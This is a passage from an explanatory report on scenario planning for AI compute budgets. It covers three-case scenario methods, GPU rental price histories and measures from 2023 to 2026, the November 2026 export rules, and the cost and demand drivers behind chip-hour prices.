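# Scenario planning for AI compute prices and availability: base, favourable and adverse cases

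## What is a three-case scenario set, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A three-case scenario set helps people plan when they must commit money before they know what something will cost. It describes three possible futures, usually labelled base, favourable and adverse, and what would follow in each if certain outside conditions held. For AI computing power, each case gives a rental price and describes how easy the chips would be to get.

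Such a set is useful in AI safety research, for example. A team that studies large models typically fixes its budget a year or two ahead, often in a grant application. Computing power may be its main input, and the price can halve or double before the team spends the money. The same grant then pays for either twice as many experiments as planned or only half, in which case the team has to drop the rest or ask the funder for more money.

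### The basic terms

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models. It now mostly means specialised chips that buyers rent by the hour. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit). A price per GPU-hour means little without the name of the chip, because Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 do different amounts of work in an hour. To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts weight each one by how much work it does relative to an H100 and give the total in H100-equivalents.

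Providers rent out the same chip on different terms. They can take back spot capacity in the middle of a job. Renters pay for on-demand capacity by the hour at a posted price, and they commit to reserved capacity under a contract for months or years. One H100 can therefore have three prices on the same day, so a case that gives "the price of compute" has to specify which one.

Availability is the share of the compute a buyer wants that the buyer can get at the quoted price and on the date it is needed. A low posted price is little help to a team with a deadline in six weeks if the wait is four months.

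A driver is an outside factor that helps determine price and availability, such as the supply of memory chips or the growth of demand for AI services. A conditional scenario is a rough estimate of what price and availability would be if the drivers took certain values, with no claim that they will.

### Forecasts, sensitivity tests and scenarios

A figure for next year's price can come from several different exercises, described here with illustrative numbers. A point forecast gives a single value, such as a 10% fall in the price of an H100-hour over the year. A probability distribution covers the whole range of outcomes, with perhaps a one in ten chance that the price falls by more than 40% and a one in ten chance that it rises by more than 50%. A sensitivity test changes one input to a price model and holds the others fixed. It might show, for example, that the rental price rises by 5%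 if memory chips cost 30% more.

A scenario changes several inputs together in a consistent way. For example, memory might cost 30% more because AI companies want more of it than its makers can produce. In that case, demand for rented chips is probably strong too, new machines arrive late, and the owners of existing machines can charge more for them. The rental price might then rise by far more than 5%, and spot capacity might be hard to find.

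Pierre Wack, the planner who made scenarios famous at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, distinguished them from sensitivity tests, which change one variable at a time. According to Futurescreening's (2015) account of later research into his papers, he held that a single variable never moves alone in the real world. "Never" is a little strong, and a sensitivity test is still the quickest way to learn which drivers deserve attention, but it gives a poor picture of a bad year, when several drivers may change together.

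Requiring scenarios to be consistent also rules out some combinations. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of scenarios for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI agents become able to speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 combinations, and the centre discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it dropped an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority without such automation. The centre concedes that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person. A compute planner would probably discard a scenario in which demand collapses while buyers wait a year for chips.

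A forecaster predicts an outcome, while a scenario planner claims only that certain drivers would lead to it. The planner can therefore be right about that link even if the outcome never happens. Millett (2009) argues in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that the distinction is less sharp, since every forecast rests on assumptions and is to that extent conditional. Most price forecasts do assume, for example, that nobody will blockade Taiwan, where much of the world's AI chip production is located. The practical difference is that a scenario planner has to write down the main assumptions, so readers can reject them.

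Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of his two Harvard Business Review articles, also complained that forecasts fail "when they are needed most". They are often reasonably accurate, because the world often does not change much, so people come to rely on them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. This is evidence against single-number forecasts more than against forecasting in general. The outcome would have done little to discredit a forecast that gave a recession a one-in-five chance. But ranges fail too. Wack also reproduces the range that one large, well-regarded oil company gave in 1978 for future oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand lay far outside it.

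### What the labels mean, and for whom

The base case is the reference scenario, which a team uses to write its first budget. People differ over what it should contain. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* recommends the most probable scenario or, if nobody can identify one, a "central" case with a clear statement of how uncertain it is. Shell's planners used a "surprise-free" scenario, which carried existing expectations forward. Wack found that it rarely came true, but he thought it essential because managers tend to reject the whole exercise if none of the scenarios reflects their own outlook. A team that budgets from a surprise-free base case should know that it may be quite unlikely.

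Which case is favourable and which is adverse depends on who is planning. For a safety team that rents chips, the favourable case is the one in which compute is cheaper or easier to get. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, would swap the labels, because it often buys its chips with borrowed money and the same case could mean trouble with its lenders. Buyers can also disagree with each other. A team that signed a two-year reservation last month gains nothing from a fall in prices and may regret the contract. Price and availability need not move together either, and a team that can wait will prefer cheap chips with a long queue, while one with a fixed deadline would rather pay double to get chips sooner.

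The label on a case means little until the reader knows whose interests it reflects and what its author assumed. Planners often leave out these assumptions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the climate scenarios published by 24 major Australian companies. Most of the companies gave limited detail on how they had built their scenarios or the assumptions behind them. This made it hard for investors to compare companies, and it allowed companies to choose scenarios that flattered them.

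### From Kahn and Wack to three cases

Scenario planning began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND, the American defence research organisation. According to Millett, Kahn described alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. He presented these paths as possibilities and saw no need to assign them probabilities. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, likewise describes the scenario as a tool for thinking about "events taken together", not a predictive device.

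Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Wack at Shell, then adapted the method to business. Wack's early attempts did not work. For Shell's French company, his team crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regulations, and got four scenarios that pointed to obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set of four for the whole group covered a wide span and was internally consistent, but top managers could not see how to act on it. Wack called such sets "first-generation" scenarios, and included any set that merely attaches numbers to an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel.

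The 1972 scenarios went further into causes. Shell's planners examined each oil-exporting country and found none that had both large reserves and a pressing need for revenue, so the exporters had little reason to pump as much as importers would want. The planners expected a supply disruption around 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973.

They also worked out what would have to happen for there to be no disruption, and called this the "three-miracles" scenario. One miracle was finding enough oil in every producing region at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each region taken singly, but thought it very small for all of them together. With three independent regions, it would be under 3%. A favourable compute case in which every driver turns out well for the buyer may be improbable for the same reason, unless the drivers have a common cause.

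Shell's success in anticipating the 1973 oil shock is easy to overstate. Its planners got the date wrong, and in the months after they presented the 1972 scenarios, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Most companies find it hard to turn scenarios into decisions, according to strategy+business. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues, fairly, that prediction was never really the purpose of scenarios at Shell, but the method owes much of its reputation to that one prediction.

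People in finance often present exactly three cases, good, middling and bad. McKinsey notes that many stock analysts use "bull, bear, and base" scenarios, and finds them boring. Chermack and colleagues mention the "crude best/base/worst cases" in investment valuation models. Planners in Shell's tradition would hardly count these as scenarios. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) warn readers not to confuse scenarios with alternative forecasts under different assumptions, using two prices for a barrel of oil as their example.

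By that standard, a compute set that consists of just three prices for an H100-hour is a first-generation set, and Wack's managers would have been right to dismiss it. A budget needs the prices, and Shell's planners put volumes and prices on their 1972 scenarios too. But the set becomes useful when each price comes with the drivers that produce it, so that a team can debate those drivers and watch for them.

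### Two readings of the outer cases

If the adverse case has the price of compute doubling, one reader might take that as the edge of a likely range, with perhaps a one in ten chance of anything worse. Another might take it as an example of how things could go badly, with no probability attached, and not necessarily the worst that could happen.

Planners have used scenarios both with and without probabilities. Wilson's team at General Electric gave its scenarios rough probabilities, while Wack refused to because he thought they would make the scenarios look like forecasts. Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, favours probabilities in organisations that are comfortable with them. The harm comes when the planner intends one reading and the reader assumes the other.

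If an analyst gives a doubling of prices as an example of an adverse case and the finance director reads it as the limit, the organisation sets aside enough to survive a doubling and plans for nothing worse. McKinsey compares this complacency to that of bankers who took comfort from models of what would happen 99% of the time and were left exposed to the remaining 1%. It also cites an investment bank whose worst case in 2001 was a 5% fall in revenue, which proved far too optimistic in the downturn that followed. The opposite mistake is to treat a price that the analyst has carefully estimated will occur about one year in ten as just a story, which leaves the team with no plan for it. McKinsey reports that managers often dismiss extreme scenarios on the ground that they "won't happen".

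Leaving the intended reading unstated also makes it harder to learn from the result later. If an outer case marks the end of a stated range, a planner can check it against the record, since prices should pass a one-in-ten figure about one time in ten. If it is an example, the planner can test only the link from drivers to price, and only if the drivers land near their assumed values. A planner who doesn't know which was intended can't tell whether a price above the adverse case is a forecasting error. One sentence beside each outer case, stating whether it is a range limit or an example, would remove the ambiguity.

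### Do people just pick the middle one?

The standard objection to three cases is that readers ignore two of them. RANE's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015) warns that people will choose the most moderate or plausible of three and forget the rest, and recommends four. McKinsey says, "Show three and people always pick the middle one." If that is right, a three-case set is in practice a point forecast, and the work on the other two cases is wasted. The evidence is consultants' experience (the McKinsey advice is described as personal conviction, from 25 years of building scenarios), so "always" should be read with some caution. Still, the complaint is old, and Wack shared part of it.

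According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's two articles, he thought that managers given three scenarios along a single dimension are tempted to choose the middle one, and that those given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario are tempted to settle on a midpoint. His ideal set still had three members, the surprise-free scenario and two "different worlds". None of Shell's three global scenarios of 2005 was a midpoint between the other two.

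A set of compute scenarios cannot fully follow this advice, because its labels rank the cases from good to bad for the buyer. But the outer cases can still differ in kind. The favourable one might come from a slump in demand that leaves chips idle, and the adverse one from a shortage in which existing customers keep their contracts and new customers get nothing. Averaging these two cases would not produce a scenario that anyone could plan for.

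Adding a fourth case probably helps less than its advocates suggest. McKinsey reports that managers who see a wide range of scenarios settle on the one or two nearest to present conditions, and they could do that with four cases or six. Leaders may also ignore a set that has no middle case. Chermack and colleagues describe a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center that drew up three distinct futures for the centre. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them and wrote their own, closer to what they already believed, though some of the team's ideas did take hold later.

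Picking the middle case has some merit, because a team needs one set of numbers for its budget. McKinsey, despite its concern about three-scenario sets, insists that a set should always contain a base case. But a team makes a mistake if it stops there, before deciding what it would cut, postpone or buy early in the other cases.

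## What has AI compute cost since 2023, and how hard has it been to get?

A base case needs a starting price, and there are several to choose from since 2023. An H100 rented for about $8 an hour in the shortage of early 2024 and for less than $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. By October 2026 the price was back up to about $2.77, and newer chips had become much more expensive. The direction of these changes is right, but the figures probably mix different kinds of rental. They also don't show whether buyers could get the chips at all, which was the bigger problem for some months of 2026.

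### The fall, 2023 to 2025

Observers disagreed even about when the price reached $2. In October 2024 the software developer Simon Willison summarised an essay by Eugene Cheah, founder of the model-hosting company Featherless (Willison (2024)). According to Cheah, the market had already gone from a shortage at $8 to an oversupply at $2, partly because companies were reselling time they had reserved and fewer new firms were building large models of their own. He advised renting H100s rather than buying them.

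The research firm SemiAnalysis has a longer record, with two measures: a composite index and contract prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the composite as an hourly average of prices from marketplaces, neoclouds and hyperscale clouds (the giant general-purpose providers, such as Amazon's), with the most weight on the hyperscale clouds. The contract figures come from a survey and give the range of the middle half of prices for a one-year commitment.

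| Period | H100, composite index | H100, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Neither column shows a price near $8. Between early 2024 and October 2025 the composite fell by about half, and the midpoint of the one-year range fell by 39%, from $2.80 to $1.70, whereas a drop from $8 to $2 would be 75%. The $8 probably describes what buyers paid for short rentals at the worst moment, which a quarterly figure would average out, while prices under $2 were ordinary for one-year contracts in late 2025. If so, the drop from $8 to $2 overstates the fall in prices because it compares short rentals with one-year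 contracts, which are cheaper.

### The fall that was supposed to continue

Before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, do the same work for much less money, so owners of the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) were expected to have to cut their prices to keep customers. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, called the practice fraud, according to the Taiwanese news report *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

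The expectation followed two years of falling prices and rested on a sensible argument, but it assumed enough Blackwell chips for everyone who wanted to switch, and demand exceeded supply. SemiAnalysis's price for a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* conceded that the fall in H100 rents, the subject of a popular piece in the same newsletter in October 2024, had not lasted. One year of rising rents does not prove that a chip will stay profitable for six, so Burry may yet be right about the accounts. Even so, a team that had budgeted for a steady fall in prices would have set aside too little for 2026.

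### The rise of 2026, chip by chip

Other indexes did not show the rise at once. SemiAnalysis's own composite was almost flat, at $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. According to the Russian news report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), H100 and B200 rents on another company's index, Ornn Data's, fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, and H100 rents began to climb only in May.

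The venture investor Tunguz reported from Ornn's index that the price of renting a B200 for an hour rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, and that the B200's premium over the older generation grew from $0.28 to $1.80. But Silicon Data, a third index company, had already put the B200 at just under $5 in January. By early August its B200 figure was $5.50 to $5.80, and its H100 figure had risen from just under $2 to nearly $3, as 聯合新聞網 reported.

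Posted prices can move in a single step. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rates by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The table below compares the old and new rates with late-November readings from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Nebius on-demand, to 30 September | Nebius on-demand, from 1 October | "Implied" rental price, 28 November | Change over the week |
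|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

EconoTimes does not name the index behind its November figures or explain what "implied" means, so the figures are more useful for comparing the four chips with each other than for budgeting.

### Why the measures disagree

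On 16 October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour. That week the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers was $3.53, 29% higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports both and warns against comparing them directly. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers tend to negotiate discounts, while the median includes advertised rates whether or not anyone pays them.

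The median also depends on which providers are in the sample. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collected posted rates from 52 providers and found that hyperscale clouds listed the same chip at three to six times the cheapest neocloud's price. By May, its posted rates for the newest chips had roughly doubled in a year, while H100 and H200 rates had stayed within a narrow band. SemiAnalysis's survey, however, had by then shown H100 contract prices rising for months.

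SemiAnalysis prefers contract prices because most of the market rents for six months or longer, at private rates that are seldom published. It surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against transactions, a few of which it arranged itself. This gives the firm unusual access, but also an interest in the market it measures. Silicon Data (2025) takes on-demand prices and adjusts them for location, cluster size and the network between the chips. It recalibrated its past figures in December 2025, so figures recorded before then may no longer match the series.

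In autumn 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures, based on Ornn's data, for how much GPU rental prices had risen since January. Two reports of those figures differ. Asianet Newsable reports increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 143%, 111% and 54%, and adds 9% for the A100, a chip from 2020.

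The Russian account may have mislabelled its figures as increases since January. They span exactly 9% to 143%, the same range Asianet Newsable reports for how far rents stood above where they would have been if each chip had lost value in a straight line over six years. Nobody has confirmed the error. Silicon Data's figures imply a rise of roughly 40% for the H100 between January and early October, closer to 35% than to 54%.

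### Availability

On-demand prices can stay stable during a shortage. Providers usually leave them unchanged for months, so utilisation, the share of their chips in use, varies from week to week instead. According to SemiAnalysis, providers cut the price when too many chips are idle, and raise it when every chip is in use and they expect demand to hold at the higher price. Posted prices therefore stay flat for long stretches and then jump, as Nebius's did in October. Between jumps, a provider may keep posting a price when it has no chips available. Utilisation is a better guide to demand in the on-demand market, though outsiders can rarely see it.

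There were some signs of the 2026 shortage by December 2025, when Silicon Data was already describing waits of several months for B200s. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and it found that every other type of chip was sold out too. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a modest cluster, half the providers it asked had nothing, and most had no Hopper chips coming off contract. Customers who wanted a new Blackwell installation had to wait until June or July, and others had already booked all the capacity due before August or September. Some buyers competed to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, while Ornn's index that spring put the chip at between $2.31 and $4.95.

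Existing customers fared much better than new ones, who could end up with no chips even if they could afford them. Some existing customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and a few committed until 2028. Customers with on-demand machines held on to them, and some renters sublet part of their clusters. Providers had competed for business as recently as mid-2025, but now they could ask for larger prepayments and longer terms, and choose the start date.

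Most of this evidence comes from one firm, which helps clients find chips and so hears from people who are struggling to find them. The contract prices rose over the same months, which supports its account. But no public series measures availability the way the indexes measure price, so planners have to estimate it from lead times and sold-out notices.

### The export rules of November 2026

American rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres abroad, many of them in South-East Asia. In early November, Nvidia itself began to restrict these rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese use.

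The US government followed within days with a rule on remote access, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence unless the recipient has an American headquarters and meets reporting conditions.

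Data centres already serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

Suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to press reports summarised in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* (Leon). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that chip sellers told neoclouds they would get no chips if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms.

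Operators who had bought chips for Chinese tenants now needed other tenants or a buyer for the chips. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes sales talks over thousands of B300s. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said providers across Asia were trying to place their spare capacity in the United States.

His company's index put the rent for a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. The rule cannot account for all of that, because rents began falling before it was announced. Jain says in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that the price was already falling in October. Even at $7.19, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier, when the price was $4.55 an hour.

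The surplus did not spread quickly to other chips either. In the EconoTimes figures, the B300 was the only one of the four whose price fell in the week to 28 November. The surplus was in chips that operators already had. New B300 orders were still taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited by Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*.

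SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, also cut its spot price for small Blackwell clusters that same week, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note reported in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). It was also offering about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour from early 2027, because the AI company Anthropic might not renew its lease on them, though neither company had confirmed this. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices into line with what large ones already paid, and did not see a price collapse.

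Elon Musk said that rents were rising for large training clusters but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). His company SpaceX rents out compute, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the falling price is more relevant to a small research team than the rising one.

The rule had the opposite effect inside China. B300 rents there rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November, according to a reseller quoted by the South China Morning Post and cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). A server with eight B300s cost about $3 million on the grey market, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Older chips showed no such premium. In October, a provider in eastern China quoted 14.58 yuan (about $2.20) per H100-hour on a five-year contract, according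 to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A team in Shenzhen could therefore need to put the rule in its adverse case, even if a team in California puts it in its favourable case.

### Prices per computation, per token and per task

Providers rent out chips by the hour, and the hourly price can rise even while the work buyers want from those chips gets cheaper.

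The price per unit of computation is a chip's rent divided by the amount of calculation it performs. In early October 2026 Silicon Data put the B200 at $5.86 an hour and the H100 at $2.77, so the B200 was cheaper for any job it could run more than 2.1 times as fast. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, but it cost 2.3 times as much in late November, according to EconoTimes' figures. The extra money pays for more and faster memory, which is worth having only for jobs that need it.

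Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. SemiAnalysis claims that Blackwell chips can now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as Hopper chips did a year earlier. If a Blackwell chip rents for three times what a Hopper chip cost then, the hardware cost of a token would have fallen by 90%, while the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by about 40%. The factor of 30 is probably close to a best case, but even a tenfold gain would cut the cost by 70%. Customers pay less only if sellers pass the saving on.

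The price of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens it uses, so it can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token halves but an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own) uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. SemiAnalysis names agents as the most visible source of growing demand in early 2026, although that growth reflects more tasks as well as longer ones.

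A team that pays for access to a company's model should therefore watch the price of tokens and how many each experiment uses. A team that reruns last year's experiment on rented H100s for the same number of hours pays the whole increase in rent, however much token prices have fallen.

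## What drives the price and availability of compute, and which drivers should define the cases?

AI chips rent for far more than they cost to own, and price drivers affect both the cost and the margin above it. A planner who knows the cost can judge how far rents could fall before providers stop buying chips.

### What a chip-hour costs its owner

Satoshi Matsuoka runs supercomputers at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, calculates what it costs to move data through a chip's memory, and the top half of his formula is the cost of owning the chip for an hour:

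cost per hour = (chip price × system multiplier) ÷ (8,760 × years of life) + power × overhead × electricity price + operations

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The multiplier covers the chassis, the network and the building around the chip. The overhead factor covers the electricity that the data centre uses for cooling and other overhead. Operations means staff and maintenance.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $40,000 for a B200. Matsuoka's other values are a price multiplier of 1.5, a life of four years, a power draw of 1 kilowatt, an overhead of 1.3, electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour and operations at $0.25 an hour. The purchase then comes to $60,000 spread over 35,040 hours, or $1.71 an hour. Electricity adds $0.10 and operations $0.25, for a total of $2.07 an hour (the parts are rounded).

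The purchase makes up more than four-fifths of that cost, so the result depends mostly on what the owner paid and how long the chip lasts. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The interest rates and the share of hours rented are illustrative, and the loans run for four years with equal yearly payments.

| Assumption changed | Cost per B200-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.07 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $2.17 |
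| The chip lasts six years | $1.50 |
| The chip costs 25% more | $2.49 |
| The owner borrows the purchase price at 10% | $2.51 |
| The owner borrows it at 16% | $2.80 |
| Customers rent the chip for 70% of the hours | $2.95 |
| Borrowing at 16%, and 70% of hours rented | $4.00 |

### Why the rent is so much higher

Silicon Data's market rate for a B200 in early October 2026 was $5.86 an hour, $3.79 above the basic cost of $2.07. The basic cost assumes an owner who pays cash, rents out every hour of four years and wants no profit. Expensive loans and some idle time raise the cost to about $4, which accounts for roughly half of the difference before any profit, so scarcity does not explain all of it.

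Zheng and colleagues' chip price of $40,000 is also doubtful, because it is a 2025 figure and hardware has become more expensive since. In November 2026, American buyers paid $96,000 to $150,000 for each B300 in an eight-chip server. At those prices, with Matsuoka's other values and no allowance for the building, a B300 costs between $3.14 and $4.68 an hour. It rented for about $7.19 that month. The purchase price of the machine therefore explains some of what looks like scarcity in the rental market, though that price may itself be high because chips are scarce.

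Rents can also fall well below the cost of a new chip. Once an owner has paid for a chip, running it for another hour costs about $0.35 for a B200 and about $0.32 for an old H100, so an owner with idle machines gains from any rent above that. In IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*, Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, uses this logic to warn that if there are ever more chips than customers, prices will go into "freefall", as they did for telecoms companies that laid too much fibre around 2000. H100 rents were rising when he spoke.

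Over a few months, the number of installed chips hardly changes, so rents depend on demand. Over a few years, high rents attract new chips, provided that companies can make, power and finance them. Drivers affect buyers mainly by changing demand or delaying new chips. Their direct effect on the cost of a chip-hour is usually smaller.

### Demand, after efficiency gains

Demand for chips grows more slowly than demand for AI, because engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with less hardware. Matsuoka estimates that the data a chip must move to produce one token falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, serving twice as many tokens a year later takes only 1.4 times as much hardware. Announced plans would increase capacity by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, multiplying it by 2.6 over the three years. On these figures, token use has to roughly double every year to keep the new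 chips in use.

Recorded growth has been much faster than that. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, nearly seven times as many. But Matsuoka argues that such counts exaggerate demand, because Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not users ask for them, some Chinese companies sell tokens below cost, and agents read the same material repeatedly. He therefore lowers his estimate of annual growth from the apparent four to seven times to two or three times. The size of that reduction is his judgement. At the low end of his range, demand would only just fill the planned capacity.

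Efficiency gains may also encourage people to use more compute. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) that more efficient models have not reduced the need for compute, because users have moved on to longer, agent-driven tasks. This was a fair description of spring 2026, but it may not hold at every price.

In April, SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back, but some customers were cutting back within two months. Ornn's spot price for a B200 fell 31%, from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). The report attributes much of the drop to companies limiting what their staff spend on AI. Uber had used up its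 annual AI budget by April and later capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Silicon Data put the B200 at $5.50 or more by early August, so the slump was probably short, though Ornn and Silicon Data measure different things.

Spending data are also hard to interpret. A Silicon Data index of what users pay for tokens nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026 and then fell almost 20%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). The index mixes prices with usage, so a fall could mean that sellers cut prices, customers moved to cheaper models or customers wanted fewer tokens. Each would affect rents differently.

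Brokers cited in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* said that by early December some AI companies regretted renting so much compute and were reselling the surplus. Two measures of AI spending had also stalled. Rental indexes stayed fairly steady, though, and one possible explanation is that some companies had too many chips and others too few, while total demand had not fallen. The indexes draw mostly on neoclouds, so they could miss a change at the largest buyers. A planner at the end of 2026 had reasonable evidence for both strong and weak demand growth.

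### Memory and advanced chips

An AI chip is a processor packaged with stacks of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make nearly all HBM. Matsuoka estimates that memory accounts for 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, while its makers moved most of their production towards HBM and servers. New factories will do little to ease the shortage before 2027 or 2028, and the leadership of SK hynix, one of the three HBM makers, has warned that it could last until 2030.

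Matsuoka assumes that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chip, will cost $58,000 per chip in 2028 if memory prices return to normal and $78,000 if the memory shortage continues. In the cost formula, the extra $20,000 adds $0.86 an hour. The chip prices are not supplier quotes, but they give an idea of the scale of the effect.

Expensive memory also reduced the number of chips that providers installed. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices in early 2026 by much more than their own costs had risen. Some operators no longer expected an adequate return, and postponed or abandoned new installations. This kept machines off the rental market, and rents rose for everyone, including people renting H100s built years before the shortage.

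Processor supply also depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, which was short of capacity on N3, one of its most advanced processes. SemiAnalysis warns that problems in such complex manufacturing are always possible and can make a shortage worse. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, can also delay finished chips.

Long construction times make chip supply easier to predict over a short period. Any factory that will open within a year is already being built, so a twelve-month plan can treat factory capacity as nearly fixed, but a three-year plan can't.

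Zheng and colleagues find that the price of a given amount of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year across several generations of chips. Matsuoka assumes a fall of 25% a year if memory becomes cheaper and 10% if it does not. A planner who extends the 30% trend is in effect assuming that the memory shortage will end.

### Electricity and permission to build

Doubling the price of electricity adds ten cents to a B200-hour, but a data centre without a grid connection supplies no chip-hours. Electricity prices and grid connections are easy to confuse because both are called "power", and a base case with a careful forecast of electricity prices may still omit grid connections, which matter more.

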